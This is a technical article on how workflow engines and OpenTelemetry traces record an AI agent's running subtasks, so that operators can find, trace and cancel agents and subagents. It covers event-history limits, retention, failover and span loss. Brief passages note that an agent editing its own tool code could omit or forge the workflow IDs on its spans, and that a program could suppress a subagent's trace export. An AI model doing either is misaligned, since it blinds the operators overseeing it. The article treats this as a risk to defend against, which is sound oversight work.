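Step Functions limits a Standard execution's history to 25,000 events, about half of Temporal's default limit, and customers can't raise this limit. When the history reaches 24,999 events, the execution waits for the next one. If that event is ExecutionSucceeded, the execution ends normally. Otherwise, Step Functions records ExecutionFailed and fails the execution, so the agent can't run a state to stop its subagents.

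Each state uses several events, so an execution can run far fewer than 25,000 steps before it reaches the 25,000-event limit. In an example from cloudonaut's *Step Functions pitfall*, each pass through a loop used nine events: five for the state that did the work, two for a choice and two for a wait. That loop could run about 2,777 times. By the same count, an agent that makes a model call, a choice and a tool call on each pass would use 12 events per pass, so it could make about 2,080 passes.

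Each execution has its own fixed limit of 25,000 events, so purging other executions' histories has no effect on it. In the forum thread *what is threshold limits for aws step functions*, one user wrongly claims that all the executions in an account share the limit, and suggests purging old histories or requesting an increase. Another user corrects this, and AWS's published quotas support the correction.

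AWS suggests three ways to avoid the limit:

- use a Distributed Map, which puts the events of each iteration in a child's history
- start a nested execution from a Task state
- use a Lambda function to start a new execution

If an agent loops indefinitely, moving some steps into child executions only delays reaching the event history limit, because each pass still adds events to the parent. The agent has to pass its remaining work to a new execution and then finish. AWS's *Continue long-running workflows using Step Functions API (recommended)* (2026) recommends starting the new execution directly from a Task state, and its example includes the parent's ID in the input. If a Lambda function starts the new execution, the old execution's history shows only a call to Lambda, and it contains the new execution's ARN only if the function returns it.

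This is looser than Temporal's Continue-As-New because starting the new execution and finishing the old one are separate steps. The developer also has to decide when to switch, for example by counting passes through the loop or by requesting the latest event from GetExecutionHistory. That event's number is also the number of events so far.

### Lambda durable functions

AWS also offers durable execution for ordinary code. Lambda is its service for running functions without managing servers. A Lambda durable function saves checkpoints and recovers by replay, much like Temporal's workflow code. One execution can last up to a year, and AWS's *Lambda durable functions* lists AI workflows among the uses.

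These functions have their own history call, AWS's *GetDurableExecutionHistory*, which lists events for the start and end of steps, waits, callbacks and calls to other functions. Some of these events contain more than their Step Functions equivalents. WaitStarted, for example, includes the scheduled end time. StepFailed can include the attempt number and the delay before the next attempt, so it doesn't necessarily mean the step is over.

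When a durable function calls another one, the ChainedInvokeStarted event has a field for the ARN of the new execution, so an operator can follow an agent's history down to its subagents. Tracing a subagent back to its parent is harder. Events have a `ParentId` field, but AWS's *get_durable_execution_state* defines this as the parent operation, not a parent execution. AWS's *GetDurableExecution* lists a trace identifier among an execution's fields, but no parent. A developer who needs to do this has to put the parent's ID in the subagent's input.

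Steps run inside the function, much like Temporal's local activities, so Lambda doesn't dispatch them separately. The library that runs a step determines whether the step's start is in the history before the step has an outside effect. AWS's *Lambda quotas* lists a fixed limit of 30,000 durable operations per execution.

The history remains available while the execution runs and for 1 to 90 days afterwards, depending on the function's settings. The default is 30 days according to the reference for the history call, but 14 days according to AWS's *Basic concepts*. Customers can delete an execution's data before the period ends.

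## What Apache Airflow's database keeps in place of an event history

Apache Airflow, an open-source scheduler for data pipelines, doesn't keep an event history, though it is often listed with Temporal and Step Functions. It stores each task's current status in a database row and overwrites the row as the task progresses. An operator can easily find what an agent is running now, but past attempts are in a separate table, and the link from one run to another may be missing.

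Developers describe a pipeline as a DAG (directed acyclic graph), a set of tasks with rules about which must finish before others begin. Each execution of the pipeline is called a DAG run. Apache Airflow's *Tasks* defines a task instance as a specific run of one task within a DAG run.

A whole agent can run inside a single task. Releasebot's *Airflow Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which reprints the project's announcements, describes an AgentOperator that does this. The operator is part of an AI package that became stable alongside Airflow 3.4.0 in November 2026. The database has one task instance for the agent, however many tools it calls. Apache Airflow's *Blog* promotes a different design, in which every model call is a separate task that Airflow can log and retry independently. Anyone who wants a database row for each model call needs this design.

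### Rows that change in place

Five tables hold most of what an operator would look for:

| Table | Contents | How it changes |
|---|---|---|
| `dag_run` | DAG runs | Airflow updates each row in place |
| `task_instance` | The current attempt at each task | Airflow updates each row in place |
| `task_instance_history` | Earlier attempts | Airflow adds a row when a new attempt replaces an old one |
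| `log` | The audit log | Airflow adds a row for each action |
| `xcom_v2` (`xcom` before 3.4) | XComs, the values that tasks save for other tasks | Tasks add values |

Airflow stores a workflow's state directly in database rows, whereas Temporal reconstructs it from the workflow's events. After a scheduler crash, the replacement scheduler reads which tasks have succeeded and starts the tasks that are ready to run, without replaying anything.

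The audit log looks more like an event history, since it records each change that someone requests through the web interface or the API. But Airflow never rebuilds its state from this log, so a missing entry wouldn't cause a failure that might reveal the gap. Administrators can also delete old records with the command `airflow db clean`. Since version 3.4, callers without a special permission don't receive entries unrelated to a DAG, such as changes to stored connections. The total count omits those entries too, so an investigator without that permission could mistake a partial list for a full one.

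Like Temporal, Airflow records a task before a worker starts it. The task instance's row passes through `scheduled` and `queued` before `running`, so it also distinguishes queued work from running work, which Temporal's history doesn't do until an activity closes.

### One task through a retry and a clear

For someone trying to stop an agent, the possible states fall into five groups:

| States | Meaning |
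|---|---|
| `none`, `scheduled`, `queued` | The task hasn't begun |
| `running`, `restarting` | A worker is running the task, or someone asked for a restart while it was running |
| `deferred`, `up_for_reschedule`, `awaiting_input` | The task is waiting without a worker |
| `up_for_retry` | An attempt failed and another will follow |
| `success`, `failed`, `skipped`, `upstream_failed`, `removed` | Airflow plans no further work on the task |

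Suppose the checkout agent's restart of the test server is an Airflow task with one retry. The first try fails and the second succeeds. A colleague then clears the task, which makes Airflow run it again. In Airflow 3.4 the database changes like this:

| Moment | Current row | Earlier attempts |
|---|---|---|
| The plan isn't ready | `none` | |
| A worker restarts the server | Try 1, `running` | |
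| The restart fails | Try 2, `up_for_retry` | Try 1, `failed` |
| A worker tries again | Try 2, `running` | Try 1, `failed` |
| The restart succeeds | Try 2, `success` | Try 1, `failed` |
| The colleague clears the task | `none`, before another try | Try 1, `failed`; try 2, `success` |

Airflow 2 originally kept much less. Apache Airflow's *AIP-64* (2024), the proposal that led to the table of earlier attempts, explains that starting a retry reset everything about the previous try, so an operator had to read the task's logs to learn even simple facts about it. Clearing a task had a similar effect. In Apache Airflow's *Source code for airflow.models.taskinstance*, from Airflow 2, the clearing code changes a running task's state to `restarting` and any other task's state to `none`. If the task isn't running, the code also erases the job identifier assigned by the executor, the component that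 passes tasks to workers.

Airflow 2.10 added the `task_instance_history` table, which keeps a record of the earlier attempt when a task is retried or cleared. Some details remain only in that table. For example, Airflow 3.3 can store the reason for a retry, but according to Apache Airflow's *Test Cases AIP 105 Pluggable Retry Policies*, Airflow clears the column holding the reason when the next attempt begins and keeps a copy in the history table.

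Before Airflow 3.4, a task instance's row kept the failed try's number and the state `up_for_retry` until the retry delay ended. Since 3.4, Airflow marks the try as failed immediately and creates the next one. A monitoring program that requests the current try during the delay therefore gets one that hasn't begun, and has to request the previous try to see the failure.

The stored attempts can also contain errors. Apache Airflow's *Release Notes* (2026) list a fix in 3.3.1 for wrong end dates and durations in the history of retried tasks, so an operator using an older release should check the logs before relying on those times.

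Clearing a task can still delete the identifier of a job it started on another system. Since 3.3, a task can save such values in a task state store. A retry keeps them, but since 3.4, clearing an individual task deletes them by default. If the cleared attempt had started a test suite on a rented machine, Airflow could delete the suite's only stored identifier while the suite was still running. Setting `keep_task_state=True` prevents this, and clearing a whole DAG run keeps the values without that setting.

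### Mapped tasks, loops and waits

Dynamic task mapping creates copies of a task at run time, for example one for each log file. The copies share a DAG ID, run ID and task ID but have different `map_index` numbers. Airflow 3.4 added loops, which repeat a group of tasks up to a fixed maximum number of times. Each pass has new task instances, but all four values can be the same from one pass to the next. A program that tracks looped tasks therefore needs the unique identifier that Airflow has given every attempt since 3.0. Airflow creates each pass only when the loop is due to continue, so the number of rows doesn't show how many passes remain.

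A task can also defer while it waits for an outside event. Its process ends, and a separate service called the triggerer watches for the event. The task instance's row stores the name of the method to call afterwards and its arguments. When the event arrives, a worker calls that method directly. Unlike replay, this doesn't rebuild the code's variables, so the programmer has to save any values the method will need.

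Resuming a deferred task doesn't count as a new try. According to Apache Airflow, older code wrongly increased the try number when a task resumed, so try numbers from those versions aren't a reliable count of attempts. Before version 3.3.1, a deferred task could also stay stuck if Airflow couldn't use its saved state. Now the task fails.

Airflow 3.3 added the `awaiting_input` state for tasks that need a person's answer, such as approval for an agent's tool call. Tasks in this state use neither a worker nor the triggerer. The request stays in the database if both services are shut down, and the agent can continue once someone has answered and the workers are running again.

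### How one DAG run starts another

If the log-reading subagent has its own DAG, the checkout agent can start it with a ready-made task, TriggerDagRunOperator. By default, this task succeeds as soon as the child run exists, so the parent can finish before the subagent does, as in Step Functions.

The parent stores its link to the child in an XCom named `trigger_run_id`. The Airflow 2 code creates the child run before saving its ID. If the worker dies between these steps, the child exists but the parent has no record of its ID. Temporal avoids this problem by storing the link before it dispatches the child.

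Retries can also break the link between parent and child. Unless the developer chooses a run ID, the operator generates one from the current time, so a second attempt starts a second child. Airflow also clears a task's XComs when a new try starts, and Releasebot lists a fix in 3.4 that does this for tasks written in languages other than Python. The parent may then have only the second child's ID while the first child is still running.

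The link is weaker from the child run's side. Apache Airflow's *Reference for Database Migrations*, which lists changes to the database's structure, shows that `dag_run` gained columns for the kind of trigger and the user responsible, but no column for a parent run through version 3.3. The run ID can also mislead, because the operator generates IDs of the "manual" type, as if a person had started the run.

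Airflow can put the parent's identity in the child's `conf`, the run's input, if the installation uses OpenLineage, an open standard for tracing which jobs produce which data. According to Apache Airflow's *OpenLineage Job Hierarchy & Macros*, the operator adds the parent task's name and OpenLineage identifier by default. Apache Airflow dates this feature to November 2025. In Apache Airflow's *Source code for airflow.providers.standard.utils.openlineage*, the function that adds these details leaves `conf` unchanged if the OpenLineage package isn't available. The identifier isn't Airflow's own run ID, so someone may need OpenLineage's records to find which run of the parent DAG it belongs to.

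A developer can avoid most of these problems by setting the IDs explicitly:

```
TriggerDagRunOperator(
    task_id="start_log_reader",
    trigger_dag_id="read_logs",
    trigger_run_id="read-logs-for-{{ run_id }}",
    conf={"parent_dag_id": "{{ dag.dag_id }}",
          "parent_run_id": "{{ run_id }}"},
)
```

Airflow fills in the parts in double braces when the task runs. A retry now produces the same child ID, so the retry raises an error instead of starting a second child. With the option `reset_dag_run`, Airflow clears and reruns the existing child but leaves its `conf` unchanged. If two parents use the same child ID with this option, the child's `conf` still identifies the first parent after the second restarts it.

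A DAG can also start when another task updates an asset, which is a named piece of data. Such a run may have several producers, so OpenLineage lists the producers as dependencies and doesn't identify a parent. Since Airflow 3.4, a DAG that depends on a single asset gets a separate run for each update by default, which makes the producer easier to identify.

### Tasks whose process has died

Each task runs in its own process, and a supervisor on the same worker sends heartbeats for it. Airflow stores the time of the latest heartbeat in the task instance's row. If heartbeats stop for 300 seconds, the default limit, the scheduler treats the task as dead and retries it or marks it as failed. Until then, a task whose machine has lost power still has the state `running`. A task stuck in an endless loop can stay in that state for much longer, because its supervisor keeps sending heartbeats. Developers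 can limit this with `execution_timeout`, which sets a maximum duration for each attempt.

Heartbeats also stop if the worker loses its connection to Airflow while the task is still running. The supervisor ends the task after too many failed heartbeats. The defaults in 3.4 allow 30 failures at five-second intervals, or about 150 seconds, so the old process should end well before the scheduler starts a new attempt. If someone raised the limit to 100 failures, the old process could continue for about 500 seconds, and two copies of the task might overlap for more than three minutes.

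The `failed` state therefore doesn't prove that the process reported an error, or even that it has stopped. According to Apache Airflow, a task can also get this state because it waited too long in the queue, its DAG file failed to load on the worker, or a person or script changed the state directly. People can also mark tasks as successful themselves. None of these states describes a job that the task started on another system.

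### What an operator can recover

Apache Airflow's *ERD Schema of the Database* warns users not to query the tables directly, because their structure can change at any time. The REST API provides most of the same information. In these calls, `RUN` stands for `/api/v2/dags/{dag_id}/dagRuns/{dag_run_id}`:

| Information | Call |
|---|---|
| Tasks running now, across all DAGs | `GET /api/v2/dags/~/dagRuns/~/taskInstances?state=running` |
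| All attempts at a task | `GET RUN/taskInstances/{task_id}/tries` |
| The child run that a task started | `GET RUN/taskInstances/{task_id}/xcomEntries/trigger_run_id` |
| A run's parent | `GET RUN`, then read `conf` |
| The asset updates that started a run | `GET RUN/upstreamAssetEvents` |
| Changes that people or scripts requested | `GET /api/v2/eventLogs?dag_id={dag_id}&run_id={dag_run_id}` |

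To include waiting work, the operator has to repeat the `state` parameter for `queued`, `deferred`, `up_for_retry` and the other unfinished states. The call for a child run returns only its run ID, so the operator also has to get the child's DAG ID from the triggering task's settings.

Current tasks and recent attempts are therefore easy to list, but whether the database records a run's parent depends on how the run started. If an agent's code starts a DAG run through the REST API, Airflow adds neither the XCom nor the parent's identity. Unless the developer saved one of them, the database may show only that the run came through the API and which user's credentials the agent used.

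## Whether to rely on event histories or on traces

An operator who needs a list of an agent's running work should take it from the event history. A trace can easily omit that work, because programs normally send a span only after the operation ends. Traces are better for finding out what happened inside an activity, and they can follow an agent from one engine into another.

| | Event history | Trace |
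|---|---|---|
| Who writes it | The engine | The program doing the work |
| Does the work wait for the write? | Yes, if the engine dispatches the work | No |
| When a task first appears | When the engine accepts the request | Usually after the task ends |
| Effect of heavy load | The engine delays or refuses new work | The program may drop spans |
| How long it lasts | While the execution is open, then for a set period | As long as the tracing service keeps it |
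| Identifier for cancelling | Yes | Only if a programmer adds one |

The middle column describes Temporal and the Standard workflows of Step Functions. Logs from Express workflows are closer to traces because AWS publishes them on a best-effort basis, without blocking or slowing down an execution.

Event histories and traces differ clearly under heavy load. Temporal's cloud service rejects requests above a customer's limits, and the client library retries them. If the overload outlasts the retries, the call fails, and a request to start an agent may be lost. This inconveniences the customer but doesn't leave an agent running without a record.

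An operator can request cancellation of a child workflow using the workflow ID and run ID in its parent's history. The workflow's own code sends the command to cancel an activity or a timer, so the operator normally cancels these through the workflow. A trace ID or span ID only identifies a record, and the engines don't accept either in a cancellation request.

### Why a running subtask may be missing from a trace

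A program that uses OpenTelemetry opens a span when an operation starts and closes it when the operation ends. A span processor then passes the span to an exporter, which sends it to the tracing service. OpenTelemetry's *Tracing SDK* specification defines two built-in processors, both of which pass on only finished spans. The simple processor passes on each span immediately, while the batch processor queues spans and by default exports them about every five seconds.

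Suppose the checkout agent's log-reading subagent has completed 40 tool calls and is stuck on the next one. The trace has spans for the 40 completed calls but none for the stuck call, the subagent or the agent, because those are still open. The operator therefore can't tell from the trace that anything is running.

Developers have complained for years that traces leave out unfinished work. In *Proposal*, posted on GitHub, arminru (2019) asked for an option to export unfinished spans. Another user in the thread described a server that did three pieces of work for a client and got stuck on the third. Jaeger, a tool for viewing traces, displayed the first two with a warning about an unknown parent, but didn't display the stuck work or the client's request.

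Programmers can work around the problem with a custom processor that acts when a span starts. OpenTelemetry allows such processors and suggests using one to list active spans. The tracing service must also accept unfinished spans, which AWS X-Ray does, according to a participant in the GitHub thread.

A simpler method is to send one short span for the request and another for the work. Temporal's tracing libraries do this. OpenObserve, which sells monitoring software, shows a `StartWorkflow` span for the request and a `RunWorkflow` span on the worker's side. The `StartWorkflow` span can reach the tracing service while the workflow is still running. If the `RunWorkflow` span is missing, the operator can't tell whether the workflow is unfinished or the program lost the span.

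### How programs lose spans

The batch processor's queue holds 2,048 spans by default, and the processor drops new spans when the queue is full. It exports up to 512 spans at a time and allows 30 seconds for each export. The exporter may retry, but if the export still fails, the whole batch is lost. If the tracing service stopped responding, a worker that finishes 100 spans a second would fill an empty queue in about 20 seconds, less than the 30 seconds allowed for one export.

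Dropping spans when the queue is full prevents a slow tracing service from holding up the program. OpenTelemetry's Go library has an option, `BlockOnQueueFull`, that makes the program wait instead, according to *batch_span_processor.go*. Waiting avoids losses from a full queue, but spans are still lost if their batch fails to export or the process crashes while they are in memory.

A crash destroys both the queue and any open spans. To reduce this loss, *Visibility Challenge* (mladjan-gadzic) proposes periodically sending incomplete spans to a separate component, which would complete them if the process died.

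Errors can also prevent a trace from being sent at all. In the thread that arminru started, a developer noted in 2024 that Semgrep, a tool that scans code for bugs, used a tracing library that hadn't been closing spans after errors. As a result, Semgrep never sent traces for runs that hit an error or a timeout inside a span, which are the traces a developer would most want to read.

Faults like this can go unnoticed because the program doesn't need its spans to run. OpenTelemetry lets application code write spans but not read them, so that programs don't base their logic on tracing data. A customer of Mistral's *Workflow observability* can turn off trace export with a single setting. An engine, by contrast, reads its own history to continue an execution, so a gap there is more likely to cause a visible failure.

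### The chance that every span survives

Small losses add up over a long run. If a program loses each span independently with probability *p*, the chance that all *n* spans of a run survive is:

```
P(all survive) = (1 − p)^n

p = 0.001, n = 200:    0.999^200  ≈ 0.82
p = 0.001, n = 2,000:  0.999^2000 ≈ 0.14
```

If 0.1% of spans are lost, about 18% of runs with 200 spans are missing at least one. For 99% of those runs to be complete, the program could lose only about one span in 20,000.

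The formula assumes that span losses are independent. In practice, full queues and crashes destroy many spans together. Suppose one run in 1,000 loses all 200 of its spans and the others lose none. The average loss is still 0.1%, but now 99.9% of runs are complete. Each incomplete run is missing 200 spans, compared with about 1.1 on average when losses are independent.

When losses come in bursts, fewer than 82% of runs therefore have gaps, but those gaps are much larger than the figure implies. Bursts also tend to come at busy times. If an agent makes 5,000 short tool calls that all end while exports are stalled, a queue of 2,048 can hold fewer than half of their spans. An average measured on quiet days is a poor guide to the losses in such a run.

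### What one missing span detaches

Each span contains its parent's span ID, which a tracing tool uses to draw a tree. If the program loses the span for a subagent that made 60 tool calls, the spans for those calls still exist, but the tool can't find their parent. It therefore can't connect them, or any spans below them, to the top of the tree. In a run of 200 spans, that is at least 30% of them.

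The detached spans still have the trace ID, so the operator knows which trace they belong to. Spans from the same tool call or subagent also share a parent ID, so the operator can group some of them. But the operator can't tell from the tree which part of the agent started the missing subagent.

The trace of a running agent is incomplete even when no spans are lost. The agent's own span normally closes last, so the top of the tree is missing until the agent finishes. Spans for unfinished subagents are missing too. A live trace is therefore least reliable for task ancestry, the chain of parent links that an operator needs when deciding what to stop.

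### Sampling

Many systems record only a sample of their traces. *Dapper* (Sigelman et al., 2010) describes Google's tracing system, whose first production version recorded about one trace in 1,024. This was enough for a busy service, because anything worth noticing would happen thousands of times. An operator trying to stop one particular agent can't rely on sampled traces, because that agent's trace may not have been recorded.

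OpenTelemetry records every trace by default. If a team sets a lower sampling rate, the library can select which traces to keep by comparing random digits in the trace ID with a threshold. Child spans normally inherit their parent's sampling result, so the whole trace is kept or discarded. At a rate of 10%, an agent has a 90% chance of leaving no exported spans.

OpenTelemetry is replacing its older ratio-based sampler because nobody specified its exact algorithm. A library in one language could record its part of a trace while a library in another language dropped its part, leaving the trace incomplete. The replacement defines exactly the comparison used to decide whether to sample a trace, but libraries must keep the old behaviour until at least January 2027.

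The caller can also control sampling. Mistral exports all traces by default, but if the request to start an execution includes a `traceparent` value, its workers follow the sampling decision in that value. A program that starts a subagent could therefore stop the subagent's spans from being exported, on purpose or by mistake. The event histories of Temporal and Standard workflows aren't sampled.

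### How long histories last

Event histories have a different weakness because the engine deletes them after a retention period. This period starts when an execution closes, so the history of a running execution remains available however long it runs.

| System | How long the record remains after closing |
|---|---|
| Temporal Cloud | 30 days by default; customers can choose 1 to 90 |
| Temporal on a customer's own servers | The customer chooses, with a minimum of one day |
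| Step Functions, Standard | 90 days; customers can ask AWS to reduce it to 30 |
| Step Functions, Express | Step Functions keeps no history; any log depends on CloudWatch settings |
| Lambda durable functions | 1 to 90 days |
| Airflow | Until an administrator deletes the rows |

On a customer's own servers, how long event histories can be kept depends mostly on disk space. According to an answer in the forum thread *Max Retention Period (was the 14 day limit removed?)*, a long retention period could fill the database, and shortening it affects only executions that close after the change.

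Software that includes Temporal may come with a much shorter retention period than its users expect. Tracecat, an automation product that runs on Temporal, sets retention to 24 hours for Docker Compose and 30 days for Kubernetes. Raising the value in Tracecat's configuration affects only new installations, so administrators of existing ones have to change the setting in Temporal itself.

### A child that outlives its parent's record

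Temporal lets a child workflow continue after its parent closes if the parent close policy is set to Abandon. Suppose the checkout agent finishes on 1 March and leaves a subagent to watch the page until June. With 30 days' retention, Temporal deletes the agent's history at the end of March.

The subagent's history still exists because the subagent is still running. Its parent fields identify the agent, so an operator who finds the subagent in April can tell which agent started it. But the event that requested the subagent no longer exists, and neither does the agent's first event. That first event contained the original question and the identity of the client that started the agent, which Temporal lists among the event's fields.

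It is harder to find the subagent from the agent, because the agent's list of children was lost with its history. The operator has to search for open executions that have the agent as their parent, using an index that can lag behind the histories.

An agent can lose part of its history while it is still running. When an agent uses Continue-As-New, each old run closes and begins its own retention period. An agent that does this every week, with 30 days' retention, will lose the history of its first run in the sixth week. A subagent abandoned in the first week might still be working but wouldn't appear in any of the agent's remaining histories. With Tracecat's 24-hour setting, the first run's history would be lost the day after that run closed.

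Deleted histories can also break a longer chain. If a subagent starts another agent and then closes, Temporal eventually deletes the subagent's history. The root field in the lowest agent's first event still identifies the run at the top, so the operator can connect the two without the missing history. Step Functions has no such field, so a deleted middle execution breaks the chain much as a lost middle span breaks a trace.

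Step Functions can lose all record of which parent started a child. If the developer didn't pass the parent's ID to the child, the only link is in the parent's history, which AWS removes 90 days after the parent closes. A child that the parent didn't wait for may still be running then.

Teams that leave subagents running should set a retention period longer than the longest subagent run, or copy the histories elsewhere. Temporal's cloud service can export closed histories to object storage in hourly batches. Customers need to turn this on before the executions they want to keep have closed, because the export may not include earlier ones.

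### What failover between regions can lose

Temporal guarantees that it stores an event before it dispatches the work, except when a whole cloud region fails. Within a region, Temporal Cloud copies each write to three availability zones (roughly, separate data centres) before acknowledging it, so the failure of one zone loses no data, according to Temporal's *Outages and Recovery Objectives (RTO / RPO)*.

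Customers can also have a replica in another region. Temporal copies events there asynchronously, so an event may be in the first region for a while before it reaches the second. Temporal's *Failovers* explains what happens when the first region fails:

1. Temporal tries to pause traffic and copy the remaining events before switching. If this works, the replica has everything.
2. If it doesn't finish within ten seconds, Temporal activates the replica anyway. Events that hadn't arrived are missing from the active history.
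3. When the first region recovers, Temporal puts the late events on a separate branch of the history and keeps only one execution open.

Suppose a worker has just begun restarting the test server when the first region fails, and the event that scheduled the restart never reached the replica. The active history doesn't list the restart, although it may still be running. The workflow code continues from that history and may request the restart again, so two restarts could be running while the history lists only one.

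Temporal aims to keep the replica less than a minute behind. It says the missing events would be permanently lost only if the first region never recovered, and that this has never happened on its cloud service. But events recovered later are of little use to an operator who has to stop an agent during the outage.

Temporal records each failover in an audit log, so the operator can see when it happened. The service also publishes how far the replica is behind, which gives a rough size for the gap. After a forced failover, it makes sense to check the workers' logs and traces for anything that began in the preceding minute.

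If an outage destroys data, customers without a replica depend on backups. Temporal makes backups every four hours, so a restored history could be missing several hours of an agent's work.

If the network between the regions fails and someone activates the replica while the first region is still working, both regions can accept writes for the same agent. Temporal reconciles the two histories after the connection returns, but until then neither is complete.

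### What traces add

Workers send spans to the tracing service without going through the engine, so the spans can survive a failure that affects the history. Traces can also include details that the history lacks even when nothing has failed. A Temporal history doesn't list an activity's attempts separately, whereas a trace can have a span for each finished attempt. According to Apache Airflow's *Observability (OpenTelemetry tracing)*, automatic retries appear as repeated spans within one trace, each with its try number, while manually clearing the task starts a new trace.

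Traces can also record what an activity does. The history might contain only "restart the test server", while the spans show a login, two requests to the server and a database query. For a local activity, which Temporal's server doesn't dispatch, a finished span may reach the tracing service before the history has any entry for the activity.

A trace can also continue from one engine to another. If a Temporal activity starts an Airflow DAG run through the REST API, neither system records a parent link. But the activity can send its trace ID and span ID with the request, which is called context propagation. The spans from both systems then belong to one trace, unless the receiving system ignores those IDs and starts a separate trace.

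Workflow engines need special support for tracing because an agent's code may move between workers over several days. OpenTelemetry's *Improving Async Workflow Observability in Dapr* describes experiments with Dapr, a platform for distributed applications that includes a workflow engine. Once the developers had restored the trace context inside the application, OpenTelemetry's Java software could record outgoing web requests without changes to the application's code.

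Replay also complicates tracing, because an ordinary tracing library would create a new span with a new ID each time Temporal reran the workflow code. Temporal's *OpenTelemetry v2 integration*, a pre-release plugin for Go, derives span IDs from the workflow so that they stay the same, and skips spans that an earlier execution of the code completed. By default, the plugin only passes trace context between workers. Developers have to set `AddTemporalSpans` to get spans for Temporal's own operations.

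### Joining the two records

The most useful link between the records is a workflow ID on each span. Temporal's automatic spans already have one, and OpenObserve recommends filtering by it to follow a single execution. Spans from other libraries, such as those for web requests, need extra code to include it.

OpenTelemetry has a feature called baggage, which carries small pieces of data along with the trace context. In the Python example below, the activity puts its workflow ID and run ID in the baggage. A custom span processor then copies them to each new span:

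```python
class WorkflowIdProcessor(SpanProcessor):
    def on_start(self, span, parent_context=None):
        for key in ("temporalWorkflowID", "temporalRunID"):
            value = baggage.get_baggage(key, parent_context)
            if value:
                span.set_attribute(key, value)

@activity.defn
async def restart_server(host: str) -> None:
    info = activity.info()
    ctx = baggage.set_baggage("temporalWorkflowID", info.workflow_id)
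    ctx = baggage.set_baggage("temporalRunID", info.workflow_run_id, ctx)
    token = context.attach(ctx)
    try:
        await send_restart_request(host)
    finally:
        context.detach(token)
```

The developer registers the processor when setting up tracing. If the test server uses the same processor and receives the baggage, its spans also get the IDs. The run ID distinguishes runs that reuse the same workflow ID.

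A lost middle span does less damage if every span carries the IDs, rather than only the top one. The 60 detached tool calls in the earlier example would still have the subagent's workflow ID, so the operator could open that workflow's history and follow its parent fields to the agent.

An operator can use the same IDs to go from the history to the traces or back. If the history shows an activity that has been outstanding for an hour, the operator can search for spans with its workflow ID to see which requests the activity has completed. If the operator finds an unfamiliar span, they can use its workflow ID to look up the history, which shows whether the execution is still open and provides an identifier for cancelling it.

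An operator can also take a trace ID from the event history and look up the trace, though sampling may have discarded it. Temporal's plugin stores the trace context in headers, under the key `_tracer-data`, and these headers can become part of the history. Temporal warns developers not to put passwords or personal data in baggage, since the history may preserve those too.

Other systems offer similar links. Apache Airflow adds the DAG ID, run ID, task ID and try number to an agent's spans if tracing is on in both the worker and the AI package. Mistral lets a program fetch a trace by its execution ID. In Step Functions, a developer can pass the execution's ARN from the context object to the code that does the work, and that code can add the ARN to its spans.

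The workflow ID on a span is only as reliable as the program that sent the span. An agent that can edit its own tool code could leave out the ID or copy another agent's. Before cancelling anything because of a span, the operator should therefore open the history under that ID and check that it contains the activity the span describes.

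## Arranging an agent so that its subtasks enter the history

An event history lists only the units a developer has created, so the developer decides how much of an agent's work an operator can see and stop. The same agent could appear as one activity or as hundreds of events across a dozen histories.

Code that chooses the next step belongs in the workflow. Anything that interacts with outside systems, including every model call, belongs in an activity. A wait should be a timer, because a pause inside an activity has no event of its own and ends if the worker dies. Subagents are harder to place. A subagent can run as part of its parent's workflow code, inside a single activity or as a child workflow, and the choice affects whether an operator can stop it without stopping the parent.

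### Three layouts for one agent

Suppose the checkout agent has its plan and is now doing three things at once. Its subagent is searching the server logs, a tool is restarting the test server, and a ten-minute timer is running.

| Layout | Outstanding in the agent's history | What an operator can stop separately | What runs again after a worker crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole agent in one activity | One activity | Nothing smaller than the agent | Everything, from the first model call |
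| Each model and tool call as an activity | Log search, restart, timer | Nothing smaller than the agent, unless the developer adds a way to do it | Calls with no recorded end |
| Each subagent as a child workflow | Subagent, restart, timer (the log search is in the subagent's history) | The subagent | Calls with no recorded end |

Putting the whole agent in one activity takes the least work, because the developer can wrap existing code without changing it. But the operator sees the same single entry whether the agent is waiting for a model or has 20 tool calls in progress. Temporal restarts a failed activity from the beginning, according to *Durable Execution with Temporal* in the manual for the Python agent framework Pydantic AI, so a crash during the ten-minute wait would make the agent restart the test server a second time. This layout suits short agents that only read data.

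If each call is an activity, the history lists every call but mixes the subagent's calls with the agent's own. Pydantic AI builds activity names from the calling agent's name, which helps an operator sort them. Two copies of the same subagent would still produce identical names. Stopping only one subagent takes extra code. In Pydantic AI, the developer can give an agent's run a cancellation token, which the workflow code triggers when it receives a message from outside.

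A child workflow gives the subagent its own identifier and history, so an operator can cancel it directly. It also keeps the parent's history short. A subagent that makes 60 calls one after another, at six events per call, would add about 360 events to the parent's history if it ran inside the parent. As a child workflow it adds about nine: two when it starts, one when it ends, and three for each of the two workflow tasks that follow. Twenty such subagents would add about 7,200 events inside the parent, or about 180 as child workflows. Temporal begins to warn when a history reaches 10,240 events.

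Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, warns against child workflows that serve only to organise code, since each one is another execution to inspect. A subagent should have its own child workflow if someone might want to stop it separately, or if it will make many calls. A helper that makes two quick model calls can run in its parent's workflow.

### Recording the model's answer

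Replay needs the model's recorded answer because that answer determines which subtasks the agent starts. Suppose the worker died while restarting the test server. If the new worker asked the model again, it might get a plan to query the database instead, which wouldn't match the history. With the original answer, the code makes the same choice and waits for the restart that the history already lists.

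The code that interprets the model's answer must be deterministic too. In the graph framework LangGraph, a developer writes functions that choose the next step. Temporal's *LangGraph integration* always runs these functions in the workflow, where they can't read the clock or draw random numbers. Because the history records the model's answers, an operator who finds an unfamiliar activity can usually find the request for it in the preceding answer.

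Temporal's *OpenAI Agents SDK integration* has a setting that lets developers run model calls as local activities, which have no event in the history until they finish. Teams that want to see model calls in progress need to leave this setting off.

### What current integrations record

Developers rarely have to build these layouts from scratch. Temporal's *Durable AI* lists 13 integrations covering ten agent frameworks, and Pydantic's *Durable Execution* lists nine engines that can run Pydantic AI. The table compares four frameworks on Temporal, including LangChain's Deep Agents, which Temporal documents in *Deep Agents integration*.

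| Framework | Model calls | Tools | Subagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Activities | In workflow code, unless the developer makes them activities | In the parent's history |
| Deep Agents | Activities | In workflow code, unless the developer wraps them | In the parent's history |
| LangGraph | The developer marks each node as an activity or workflow code | Same as for model calls | In the parent's history |
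| Pydantic AI | Activities | Activities, unless the developer opts out | In the parent's history, in one activity or as child workflows |

With the OpenAI Agents SDK and Deep Agents, an ordinary tool runs as workflow code and adds no activity to the history. This is harmless if the tool sorts a list, but if it sends a web request, the history won't record the request, and replay could send it again. Temporal tells developers to put such tools in activities. The Deep Agents plugin warns about unwrapped tools, but some ways of building an agent bypass the warning.

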